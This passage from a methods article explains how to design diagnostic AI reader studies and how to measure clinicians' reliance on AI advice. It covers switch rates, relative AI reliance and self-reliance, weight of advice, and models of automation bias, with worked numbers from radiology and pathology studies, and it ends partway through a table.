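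Radiologists who were more accurate without AI were generally still more accurate with it. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a more recent meta-analysis from 2026, is consistent with this. After adjusting for the type of scan, it found that junior clinicians using AI were less accurate than senior clinicians using it. Without that adjustment, the difference wasn't significant. Neither result shows which group improved more, because junior readers can improve more than senior readers and still be less accurate.

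### What to decide before the study starts

A reader study can produce dozens of results, so researchers who choose the main one after seeing the data can usually find something favourable. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* reported a modest improvement in AUC, shorter reading times and no significant change in accuracy. Whether such a study counts as a success depends on which of these was the *primary endpoint*, the result that the main conclusion is based on. Researchers should name one in advance and match it to the claim they hope to make, because AUC can change even when the reader's decisions do not.

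Researchers should also state the smallest improvement worth having. In the MRI study of the aorta, the difference in AUC between the two displays was 0.044, with an interval from just below zero to 0.088. If a difference of 0.08 would matter to patients, the study can't show whether the true difference is negligible or important. Hillis and Schartz recommend planning around the smallest clinically important difference rather than the difference found in a pilot study. Researchers can then find out before recruitment whether they need more readers than the budget allows.

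For an AI meant to save time, it may be enough to show that accuracy doesn't fall by much. In a *non-inferiority* study, the researchers set a margin, the largest loss they would accept, such as 0.03 in AUC. They then check that the whole confidence interval for the aided-minus-unaided difference lies above −0.03. Such a study isn't necessarily smaller. If they expect a true gain of 0.02, they need about as many readers and cases as they would to detect a gain of 0.05. They should set the margin before seeing any results, or they could choose one just wide enough to pass.

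The plan should also specify which readings the researchers will exclude. A reader may drop out after one session, the software may fail on some images, or the panel may be unable to classify a case. Excluding readings in which the AI took too long, for example, could remove the hardest cases from only the aided readings. The plan should include the statistical model, with its method for handling clustering, and list any subgroups. Guo and colleagues finalised their plan before analysing the outcomes and described their subgroup results as hypothesis-generating because they hadn't corrected for multiple comparisons.

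In the United States, makers of certain image-analysis products must describe their prespecified test methods and data to the FDA. The agency also recommends that manufacturers ask it to review their protocol before the study starts. Other researchers can post their plan on a public registry so that readers can compare it with the published analysis.

STARD is the main reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Its extension STARD-AI, published in 2025, adds items on the data, the AI system, how researchers evaluated it, and whether it works equally well for different groups of patients. For randomised trials of AI, CONSORT-AI covers the report and SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol. CONSORT also has an extension for crossover trials, and DECIDE-AI covers small early studies in live care. A crossover reader study may need both STARD-AI for the diagnostic test and the crossover extension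 for the order of the sessions. Researchers should also publish V_TR, V_e and the three covariances, ideally with the anonymised readings, so that others can check the standard error and plan the next study.

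## Measuring reliance from changes of mind

In the first phase of the prostate MRI study by Chen and colleagues, the radiologists' diagnoses matched the AI's in about 70% of readings before they saw its output. Their final diagnoses matched the AI's in 75.5% of readings, so the output raised agreement by less than six points. The final agreement rate alone would therefore overstate how much the radiologists relied on the AI.

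Agreement is a poor measure of reliance because two competent readers will agree on most easy cases even without knowing each other's answers. A radiologist who agrees with the AI may have barely glanced at its answer. Measuring reliance therefore requires knowing what she decided before she saw that answer, which a sequential design records.

### Eight possible outcomes

The initial decision, the AI's advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Chen and colleagues' averages are enough to work out how often each one occurred. On average, radiologists initially disagreed with the AI on 22.6 of the 75 cases. They switched to its answer in 4.6 of these, and 78.4% of those final decisions were correct. They kept their initial decision in the other 18.0, and 44.4% of those were correct.

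When the only possible answers are yes and no, either the radiologist or the AI is right in each disagreement, but not both. The AI was therefore right whenever the radiologist switched to a right answer (4.6 × 0.784 = 3.6 cases) or kept a wrong one (18.0 × 0.556 = 10.0 cases). In total, it was right in about 13.6 of the 22.6 disagreements and wrong in the other 9.0.

| Initial decision | AI's advice | Final decision | Cases per radiologist | What happened |
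|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 38.0 | Kept a right answer that the AI shared |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0.4 | Dropped a right answer that the AI shared |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8.0 | Resisted wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1.0 | Followed wrong advice (over-reliance) |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 3.6 | Accepted a correction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10.0 | Rejected a correction (under-reliance) |
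| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Corrected a mistake that the AI shared |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 14.0 | Kept a mistake that the AI shared |

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure reliance only on the four middle rows, where the reader and the AI disagreed at first. If they agreed at first and the reader kept her answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes these cases for the same reason.

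Many studies include them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Ten used an older definition that compares the AI's advice with the final decision and ignores the initial one. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. For the prostate study, the two definitions give opposite pictures:

| Definition | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
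|---|---|---|
| Final decision only | 15.0 of 23 cases with wrong advice (65%) | 10.4 of 52 cases with right advice (20%) |
| Change of mind after a disagreement | 1.0 of 9.0 cases (11%) | 10.0 of 13.6 cases (73%) |

The radiologists look far too trusting by the older definition but stubborn by the newer one. Most of the difference in over-reliance comes from the 14 cases in which the radiologist had already made the same mistake as the AI on her own, so it makes little sense to attribute those mistakes to the AI.

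However, leaving out the agreed cases can miss a harmful effect, because an AI that confirms a wrong answer may discourage a reader from looking again. The radiologists corrected none of the mistakes they shared with the AI, but they might have corrected a few on a second look without it.

### The switch rate and two ratios

The *switch rate* is the share of initial disagreements in which the reader changes to the AI's answer. Chen and colleagues' radiologists had a switch rate of 4.6 / 22.6 = 20.4%. Papers use different denominators. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) divides by initial disagreements, whereas *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) divides a similar count by all the AI's recommendations, which would give 6% for Chen and colleagues' radiologists.

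Schemmer and colleagues replace the switch rate with two ratios, one for right advice and one for wrong advice:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong initial decisions corrected after right advice / all wrong initial decisions that met right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right initial decisions kept against wrong advice / all right initial decisions that met wrong advice

In the prostate study, the radiologists accepted about 27% of the corrections available to them (RAIR = 3.6 / 13.6) and resisted about 89% of the wrong advice (RSR = 8.0 / 9.0).

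The switch rate of 20.4% doesn't distinguish between following right advice and following wrong advice. The same 4.6 switches would have raised accuracy by about six points if they had all followed right advice, and lowered it by as much if they had all followed wrong advice. Switch rates for individual radiologists have the same problem. One radiologist switched in six of her eight disagreements, four times rightly and twice wrongly, for a net gain of two cases. Another switched in only six of 29, but was right every time and gained six cases.

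#### Telling right advice from wrong

Neither ratio means much without the other. A reader who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who always ignores it has a RAIR of 0% and an RSR of 100%. A reader who switches at random in 30% of disagreements has a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 70%. In each case the ratios add up to 100%, because the reader treats right and wrong advice alike. A sum above 100% suggests that the reader can tell right advice from wrong to some extent.

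For the radiologists in Chen and colleagues' study, the sum was about 115%. They switched after 27% of right advice and 11% of wrong advice, a difference of about 15 points. Treating the readings as independent gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 27 points, but the true interval is probably wider. The difference does not prove that the radiologists could judge the AI's output. They may simply have switched on the cases they felt least sure about, which were probably also the ones they were most likely to have got wrong.

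Reporting both RAIR and RSR matters when researchers test a change to the AI, such as adding explanations. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based on features of the case, but people who saw examples had a lower RSR than people who didn't. A researcher who reported only one of these results would have recommended the examples or warned against them, depending on which result it was.

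A single score can hide the same trade-off. When an AI is usually right, people can raise a score for appropriate reliance just by following its advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

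Accuracy has the same weakness, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. If Chen and colleagues' radiologists accepted every AI answer, their accuracy would rise, but they would no longer catch any of the AI's mistakes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates how often people follow the AI from how well they distinguish between cases.

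### When holding firm is sensible

A switch rate of 20% sounds low, but whether it is too low depends on who tends to be right when the reader and the AI disagree. For the prostate study, the options compare as follows:

| Policy | Right in 22.6 disagreements | Accuracy on all 75 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always ignore the AI | 9.0 | 63.2% |
| What the radiologists did | 11.6 | 66.2% |
| Always follow the AI | 13.6 | 69.3% |
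| Follow it only when it is right | 22.6 | 81.3% |

The radiologists would have done better on average by always following the AI. They were right in 51% of the disagreements, about the same as if they had tossed a coin each time. They could pick out good advice to some extent, but they kept their own answers so often that this helped them little. Chen and colleagues call this under-reliance. The evidence for under-reliance is modest because the AI's lead over the aided radiologists could be due to chance.

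With yes/no answers, researchers can tell which of the first and third policies is better by comparing the overall accuracy of the reader and the AI. The two get the same score on the cases where they agree, so whichever is more accurate overall must also be right more often when they disagree. One of the eight radiologists was right on 52 of the 75 cases without help, as many as the AI. They disagreed on 26 cases, and each was right on 13, so that radiologist would have lost nothing by ignoring the AI. The radiologist who switched in six of 29 disagreements was less accurate alone than the AI, which was right in 19 of the 29.

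The rule casts doubt on one of Campagner and colleagues' recommendations. They analysed a study in which 12 radiologists looked for injuries on 120 knee MRI scans, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The radiologists changed only about 6% of their decisions. Campagner and colleagues conclude that the radiologists overlooked correct advice too often, and suggest an information campaign about the technology's potential. But the radiologists were right 79% of the time without the AI. Even if the campaign persuaded them to follow all of its advice, their accuracy would rise by only about one percentage point. They would benefit much more from a way to tell which advice was right.

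Whether they could learn to do so depends on the kind of mistakes the AI makes. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if its errors follow no recognisable pattern, a reader does best to follow the AI always if it is more accurate than she is overall, and never if it is less accurate. If the errors do follow a pattern, she may be able to do better than either policy. Some of Chen and colleagues' radiologists thought the AI was weak on lesions in the transition zone, the inner part of the prostate. If they were right, they could have improved their results by overruling it there and deferring to it elsewhere.

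The rule also treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. The eight radiologists wrongly rejected the AI's advice in 80 readings. Of these, 63 were false alarms, in which the radiologist suspected significant cancer in a patient who didn't have it, and 17 were missed cancers. Under-reliance in this study therefore mostly led to false alarms, which Chen and colleagues attribute to radiologists' habit of sending doubtful cases for biopsy. That habit doesn't justify sticking with their own readings here, because the AI alone had both higher sensitivity and higher specificity than the unaided radiologists, but it might with a different AI.

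Readers who keep their answers when the AI disagrees may also help a group. Chen and colleagues took a majority vote of the eight aided radiologists, which was right on 55 of the 75 cases, three more than the AI. If every radiologist had always followed the AI, the vote would have matched it. The advantage may have been luck, because in phase two the vote was right on 75 of 100 cases and the AI on 76. Still, the first result is a reason to be careful about counting every rejected correction as a loss.

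### When the answer is a probability

A reader who gives a probability can move part of the way towards the AI. The *weight of advice* measures how far:

Weight of advice = (final − initial) / (AI's answer − initial)

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 30%, sees that the AI says 80%, and revises her answer to 45%. She has moved 15 of the 50 points between them, so the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. Other cases are harder to interpret:

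| Initial | AI | Final | Weight of advice | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% | −1 | She moved away from the AI |
| 78% | 80% | 84% | 3 | A small move looks enormous |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | Undefined | There was no gap to close |

Dividing by the gap between the reader's answer and the AI's causes problems when the gap is small, because an ordinary fluctuation in the reader's answer then produces an extreme weight. A few extreme weights can dominate an average. If nine cases have a weight of 0.3 and one has a weight of 3, the average is 0.57, although the reader moved only 30% of the way toward the AI's answer in nine of the ten cases.

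Researchers could leave out cases with small gaps, as long as they choose the threshold in advance. They could also keep all the data and fit a line through zero that uses the size of the gap to predict how far the reader moved. The slope is a weight of advice in which large gaps count for more. If the nine ordinary cases had gaps of 50 points and the odd one had a gap of two, the slope would be 0.30.

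They should also keep the minus signs. Campagner and colleagues print the formula with absolute values, which would turn the −1 in the first row into 1 and give a reader who moved away from the AI's answer the same score as one who adopted it.

Like the switch rate, the weight of advice doesn't reflect whether the advice was good. A radiologist who moves from 30% to 45% gets closer to the truth only if the patient has cancer. Researchers can calculate the weight separately for cases where the AI's probability was closer to the truth than the radiologist's first answer and cases where it was further away. They also need a yes/no answer, because a move from 30% to 45% may not change what the radiologist does. For a yes/no answer, the weight is 1 if the radiologist switches and 0 otherwise, so its average over the disagreements is the switch rate.

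### Measures that rank readers differently

Different measures of reliance can put the same readers in a different order. Campagner and colleagues found an example in a study of seven orthopaedists who looked for spinal fractures on 12 X-rays, before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis and a heatmap. They divided the orthopaedists by how confident they were on average:

| Measure | Less confident | More confident |
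|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 80% | 73% |
| Rise in agreement with the AI, after allowing for chance | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Appropriate reliance score | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Odds of a right answer with AI, divided by the odds without it | 0.92 | 2.86 |

The less confident orthopaedists became slightly less accurate after seeing the AI's output, while their more confident colleagues improved (last row). Yet on the first three measures, the less confident group used the AI more, and apparently better.

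The appropriate reliance score explains part of the conflict. Readers earn credit for accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice. A reader who agrees with the AI also earns credit if her confidence rises when both are right or falls when both are wrong. A reader who is already certain of a right answer can't become more confident, so she gets no credit when the AI confirms it. A reader who drops a right answer that the AI shared also gets no credit, so her mistake scores the same as the first reader's correct answer. Campagner and colleagues report that the less confident orthopaedists did sometimes drop such answers, and suggest that people who doubt their own judgement may begin to doubt an AI that agrees with it.

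The groups are too small to show which kind of orthopaedist benefits more from AI. Each contributed only a few dozen decisions, and the intervals around the two odds ratios overlap (0.42 to 2.04 and 1.62 to 5.04). Campagner and colleagues present the study mainly to illustrate their measures, and they advise researchers to choose a few that suit their setting.

They also criticise RAIR and RSR for using only part of the data, and propose odds ratios calculated over all the cases. Their measure of over-reliance compares the odds of following wrong advice with the odds of resisting it. In the prostate study, radiologists followed wrong advice in eight readings and resisted it in 64, which gives (8/592) / (64/536) = 0.11. The other readings hardly affect the result, which is close to 8/64, so including them adds almost no precision. RSR describes the same 72 readings and is easier to understand.

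Whatever measure they prefer, researchers can publish the eight counts for each reader, split into diseased and healthy patients. Anyone can then calculate the other measures for yes/no decisions, except those that use confidence. If there are more than two possible diagnoses, researchers should publish the answers themselves, because a table of right and wrong answers doesn't show when a reader and an AI give different wrong answers, or when a reader switches from one wrong answer to another.

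### Benefits that these measures miss

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that these measures miss much of what clinicians gain from AI. The measures assume that a clinician either accepts or rejects an answer, but she may accept only part of a recommendation. They also assume that her goal is the same as the AI's task. If an AI wrongly reports a tumour and a doctor believes it, researchers would count this as over-reliance, even though the doctor might then order a test that reveals another illness. Clinicians may also use an AI's explanation to talk to a patient or justify a decision to a colleague, and neither use appears in a table of right and wrong diagnoses.

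The objection is convincing for software that summarises records, suggests treatments or helps a team coordinate its work. It is weaker for a typical reader study, where the AI and the radiologist answer the same question and the product is meant to improve her answer. If radiologists find the software useful in other ways but reject three quarters of its corrections, the maker still needs to know. An extra test after a false alarm costs money, may harm the patient and will usually find nothing, so it is not a benefit in itself.

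Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring reliance, but in more realistic studies, for example ones in which radiologists write their diagnosis as free text, as they would for a real patient. Researchers can make a sequential study somewhat more realistic by asking the reader, before and after she sees the AI's output, what she would do next, such as order a biopsy, repeat the scan in six months or do nothing. If they recorded only her diagnosis, a radiologist who still thinks a patient has no cancer but now wants a follow-up scan would count as ignoring the AI. If they also record her plan, they can see that the AI influenced her and judge whether the scan was a good idea.

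## Measuring reliance without an initial decision

In concurrent reading, the AI's output is on the screen from the start, so nobody records what the reader would have decided alone. To count changed decisions in a crossover study, researchers compare the reader's answer with the same reader's unaided answer from another session. If each reader sees a case only once, they compare it with the answers of other readers who saw the case without AI. But a radiologist may answer differently on another day for reasons unrelated to the AI, and two radiologists often disagree, so a difference between answers doesn't necessarily mean the AI changed a decision.

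### Changes that the AI did not cause

Suppose a radiologist gives yes/no answers on 200 cases, and would change 15% of them if she read the cases again. She will then change 30 answers between two sessions with no AI at all. If her accuracy stays the same, about 15 of those changes will be from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong. Her second session might look like this:

| Second session | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain |
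|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided again | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| With AI | 29 | 17 | 12 |

A researcher who had only the bottom row would attribute 29 corrections and 17 mistakes to the AI. Reading with the AI produced only 14 more corrections and two more mistakes than rereading without it. The net gain is 12 cases either way, because her inconsistency adds 15 cases to each column. A crossover can therefore estimate the average gain fairly while exaggerating both how often the AI corrected her and how often it misled her.

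The subtraction doesn't show exactly how many mistakes the AI caused, because the AI can also prevent mistakes. If it prevented five of the 15 she would have made without it, it must have caused seven of the 17 she made with it.

How often clinicians change their own answers depends on the task. Pathologists in *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017) interpreted 60 breast specimens twice, at least nine months apart. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* reports that they gave the same diagnosis both times for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of early cancers confined to the milk ducts, and 53% of benign samples with abnormal cells.

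Clinicians can judge the same case differently even a day or so later. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists judged whether the share of tumour cells carrying the protein PD-L1 was above a cut-off, then judged the same samples again on a second day. Across 4,441 pairs of readings, they changed 4.1% of their answers with a cut-off of 1% and 8.6% with a cut-off of 50%, with changes in both directions.

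#### The LitePath study

In *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology*, Cai, Jin and colleagues (2026) attribute every change between sessions to the AI. They tested LitePath, an AI that analyses tissue slides, in a crossover study with a four-week washout. Four pathologists decided whether each of 120 lung tumours had started in the lung or spread from elsewhere.

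| Pathologist | Right without AI | Right with AI | Right only with AI | Right only without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior 1 | 94 | 110 | 25 | 9 |
| Junior 2 | 92 | 111 | 27 | 8 |
| Senior 1 | 111 | 117 | 8 | 2 |
| Senior 2 | 113 | 118 | 7 | 2 |
| All | 410 of 480 | 456 of 480 | 67 | 21 |

Cai and colleagues call a case "AI-rescued" when a pathologist missed a metastasis without AI and recognised it with AI. They call a mistake "AI-induced" when a pathologist was right only without AI. But Junior 2 and Senior 2 read the cases with AI first and alone four weeks later. When one of them was right only with AI, the mistake came after the correct reading, so the AI couldn't have corrected it.

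Some of the mistakes counted as AI-induced may also be due to ordinary inconsistency. If these pathologists changed their answers as often as those who scored the protein, they would have changed 20 to 41 of 480 answers even without AI. Half of those changes, or 10 to 20, would have been from right to wrong, which could explain half to nearly all of the 21 mistakes. This is only a rough guide because the tasks are different.

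Another clue is that the pathologists rarely got the same case wrong twice. With AI, they were wrong on three of the 70 readings they had got wrong without it (4%) and on 21 of the 410 they had got right (5%). People normally repeat mistakes on difficult cases, so the first rate would be expected to be higher. Many of the unaided mistakes may have been slips that a second unaided reading would also have corrected. Alternatively, the pathologists may have mostly adopted the answers of an AI that made its mistakes on different cases.

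#### Reading some cases unaided twice

To tell these explanations apart, the study needed some cases that the pathologists read unaided twice. For example, Cai and colleagues could have randomly chosen 40 of the 120 cases for each pathologist to read without AI in both sessions, giving 160 pairs of unaided readings. If the pathologists had changed 10% of those answers, the 95% interval would have run from about 5% to 15%, even if the pairs were independent. The control is imprecise in a small study, and it would have reduced the number of aided readings by a third. The gap between sessions should be the same for control and aided cases, since readers may become less consistent over longer gaps.

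Without a control, researchers can at least check whether the reader's new mistake matches the AI's. In the lung pathology trial described earlier, Guo and colleagues found 32 pairs of readings in which a pathologist was right without AI and wrong with it. Under Cai and colleagues' labels, all 32 would have counted as errors caused by the AI, but only 12 met Guo and colleagues' stricter definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

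A reader who makes the same mistake as the AI may not have relied on it, because the same features of a case can mislead both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured how often this happens in a randomised study. The software suggested a diagnosis in every consultation, but physicians in the control condition couldn't see it. When the suggestion was wrong and visible, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When it was wrong and hidden, they did so in 19 of 47 (40%). Most of the matches that looked like over-reliance would therefore probably have occurred anyway. After adjustment, the odds of a match were 2.1 times as high when the suggestion was visible, with an interval from 0.9 to 5.2, so the study doesn't clearly show that seeing the suggestion made a difference.

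*AISIM* used the same kind of comparison and found a clearer effect. When the AI's top three suggestions were all wrong, the odds that participants' answers matched the AI's were 3.8 times as high with the tool as without it (interval 1.6 to 8.8).

### Randomly assigned advice

Researchers can get a cleaner estimate of reliance by randomly assigning the readers of each case to see no advice, correct advice or wrong advice. Each reader sees the case only once, so the design suits concurrent reading and needs no washout.

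Suppose the case is a chest X-ray without pneumonia, and readers wrongly report pneumonia at these rates:

| Advice shown | Readers who report pneumonia |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Right ("no pneumonia") | 8% |
| Wrong ("pneumonia") | 45% |

Of every 100 readers who saw the wrong advice, 45 agreed with it. About 20 of those would have made the same mistake alone, so the advice accounts for the other 25. Since 80 readers would have been right without advice, it misled 25 of 80, or 31%. Correct advice reduced mistakes from 20 to 8 per 100 readers, so it corrected 12 of 20, or 60%. The first percentage is an estimate of over-reliance and the second of accepted corrections. A sequential design measures both from changes of mind.

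The calculation assumes that advice never pushes a reader away from the answer it recommends. If the wrong advice prompted three readers to look again and notice that the lungs were clear, it must have misled 28 others to produce a net change of 25. The design also gives only the average effect on the group, so it can't identify which readers were misled.

Using a single case would require many readers. With 40 readers and 15 cases, each reader could see five cases under each condition, giving 200 readings per condition. The margin of error on the 25-point rise would be about nine points if the readings were independent, and larger in practice. The wrong advice must also resemble a real AI's mistakes, which is the usual difficulty with planted errors.

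#### Why the same cases must appear with and without the advice

Many studies split their results by whether the AI was right. Thirteen of the studies covered by the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* did so, and they often found that wrong advice lowered performance. But an AI tends to be wrong on difficult cases. If readers score 80% where the AI is right and 55% where it is wrong, they might have scored 75% and 60% without it. The wrong advice would then have lowered their score by five points, even though their two scores with the AI differ by 25.

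Making wrong advice realistic can create the same problem. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 clinicians decided whether injured patients needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical intervention. Each received nine correct recommendations and three incorrect ones, which the researchers made believable by attaching them to borderline decisions. Clinicians would probably make more mistakes on those decisions even without advice, so comparing correct with incorrect recommendations would overstate the harm from incorrect advice. The fair comparison is with clinicians who made the same borderline decisions unaided.

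Researchers can collect those unaided decisions by withholding the advice on a few cases chosen at random. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians chose treatments for four to six complex cases each and saw AI advice on all but one. A computer picked that case at random, so the researchers could collect some unaided decisions on every case. Together, the physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, from the 14 to 16 available, so one physician's unaided choice is a poor guess at what another would have done alone. Researchers can compare the average quality of the aided and unaided choices, but they can't tell which physicians changed their minds.

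#### Two studies of deliberately flawed advice

In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. They saw two patients without AI, then six with AI, and finally one with advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist. Three of the six AI predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased model diagnosed pneumonia from signs of old age on the X-ray, such as low bone density.

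Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were images highlighting the areas behind each prediction. These images could highlight areas outside the lungs, but the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points when clinicians saw them. The difference of 2.3 points between the two losses could easily be due to chance (interval −2.7 to 7.2).

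The two cases without AI always came first, so the comparison with unaided accuracy also includes any effect of practice or fatigue. Both kinds of AI prediction came later, so practice or fatigue is less likely to explain the gap of about 14 points between them.

A more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects physicians from bad advice. Its 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Researchers randomly assigned them to receive suggestions that were either error-free or contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that physicians given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

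The trial had no group without advice, so it can't separate the harm of wrong suggestions from the benefit of right ones. If the two groups differed by ten points, wrong suggestions might have lowered scores by ten points, or right ones might have raised them by ten. Only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, which also reduces the measured effect. If the flawed suggestions affected only the physicians who consulted it, a ten-point difference between the full groups would mean a difference of about 14 points (10 / 0.7) among those physicians.

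### Following the AI too rarely, or in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* shows how to calculate how much accuracy a reader loses by following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much by following it in the wrong cases. The calculation still requires the reader's own answer, but that answer can come from an earlier unaided session.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree on 40 yes/no cases. In 20 of them, the scan is clear, and the AI is right 80% of the time. In the other 20, the scan is blurred because the patient moved, and the AI is right 20% of the time. The radiologist follows the AI on ten clear scans and five blurred ones.

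| Policy | Times the AI is followed | Right answers out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI, or never follow it | 40 or 0 | 20 |
| What the radiologist did | 10 clear, 5 blurred | 23 |
| Best use of 15 switches | 15 clear | 29 |
| Best policy | 20 clear | 32 |

The framework calls the top row's score the *rational baseline*, the better of always following the AI and never following it. The bottom row is the *rational benchmark*, the best anyone could do by choosing between the two answers with the information available. The difference, 32 − 20 = 12 cases, is the most that the radiologist could gain from combining her judgement with the AI's. The framework then divides her shortfall from the benchmark into two parts:

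Reliance loss = (best policy − best use of the same number of switches) / possible gain = (32 − 29) / 12 = 25%

Discrimination loss = (best use of the same number of switches − actual score) / possible gain = (29 − 23) / 12 = 50%

She achieved the remaining 25% of the possible gain. Persuading her to follow the AI more often could recover at most three cases, while teaching her to distrust it on blurred scans could recover six, even if she followed it just as often overall.

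The distinction changes the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suggested that explanations didn't help because they led people to over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than the best policy would, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so an intervention that only made people more sceptical would have achieved little.

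The best policy is hard to estimate when every case is different. In the example, the researcher knows that the AI fails on blurred scans, but a real study may have no such rule. If researchers treat each image as its own category, the best policy becomes "follow the AI only when it is right", which nobody could do without knowing the diagnosis. In the prostate MRI study, this would set the benchmark at 81.3%. The framework treats such a figure as an upper bound. To get a lower bound, researchers group similar cases and check on separate data that the policy still works. A study with 75 cases could support only a few such groups, so the two bounds might be far apart.

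A reader's inconsistency also affects the result if her own answer comes from another session. A radiologist who said "cancer" last month might say "no cancer" today even without help. If the AI also says "no cancer", the researchers will count her as having followed it.

Researchers can use similar methods before a reader study to check whether the AI adds useful information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compared five AI models for a heart diagnosis by how much information each offered beyond the radiologists' reports. If a model adds almost nothing, even perfect reliance on it won't improve diagnosis.

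### How much weight readers give the AI

When readers give probabilities, researchers can estimate how they combine the AI's evidence with their own. Agarwal and colleagues did this to explain why an AI that outperformed most of their radiologists had almost no average effect on accuracy.

Their model uses odds. A probability of 40% corresponds to odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. The AI's output counts as evidence according to how much more likely that output is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. An output that is three times as likely when the abnormality is present should triple the odds. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying becomes adding, and the model gives each source a weight:

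log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(reader's own odds)

A reader who combines the evidence correctly has *b* = *d* = 1. If *b* is greater than *d*, she gives the AI's evidence too much weight relative to her own, which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation bias*. If *b* is less than *d*, she gives it too little, which they call *automation neglect*.

They also consider a separate mistake, *signal dependence neglect*, in which the reader treats overlapping evidence as independent. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so a shadow that raises her suspicion often raises the AI's probability too. If she treats the AI's output as wholly new evidence, she counts the shadow twice.

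Suppose 15% of patients have the abnormality, the radiologist puts the chance at 40% from the X-ray, and the AI gives 35%. If the AI usually gives 50% on X-rays that this radiologist puts at 40%, its 35% is lower than she should have expected, and she ought to become less suspicious. Comparing the 35% with the 15% for the average patient instead makes the AI's output look like evidence of disease, because going from 15% to 35% multiplies the odds by about three.

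| How she combines the two | Final probability |
|---|---|
| Allows for the overlap, with full weight on both | Below 40% |
| Ignores the overlap, with full weight on both (*b* = *d* = 1) | 67% |
| Ignores the overlap, with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88 | 48% |

The weights in the bottom row are Agarwal and colleagues' estimates for their radiologists. Their best-fitting model combined automation neglect with signal dependence neglect. Automation neglect alone would make a reader move in the right direction but not far enough, so the AI would still help her. Signal dependence neglect, or ignoring the overlap, can move her in the wrong direction. In this example, giving the AI little weight limits that error, and training her to trust it more would make her answer worse unless she also learned to allow for the overlap.

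*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in a separate experiment. Participants gave weight to their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

#### Where the AI helped and where it harmed

The model helps explain why the AI helped these radiologists when its probability was near zero but harmed their accuracy when it was mid-range. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists became more suspicious on average after seeing the AI's output, although correct use of the evidence would have made them less suspicious. Too few patients had predictions above 80% to show the effect in that range.

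Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by the radiologist's unaided probability. The AI improved accuracy when the radiologist was uncertain and reduced it when the radiologist was confident that an abnormality was absent. This result is weaker evidence, because ordinary inconsistency between readings would produce some of the same pattern. A radiologist who gives an abnormality a probability of 2% in one reading will tend to give it a slightly higher one in the next, with or without AI. Most abnormalities are absent, so that small rise counts as a loss of accuracy. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem, because the prediction is the same in every reading.

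A further test divided the readings by what signal dependence neglect would predict. Negative numbers mean that the AI moved radiologists closer to the reference standard:

| Prediction | Share of readings | Observed effect | Effect in the fitted model |
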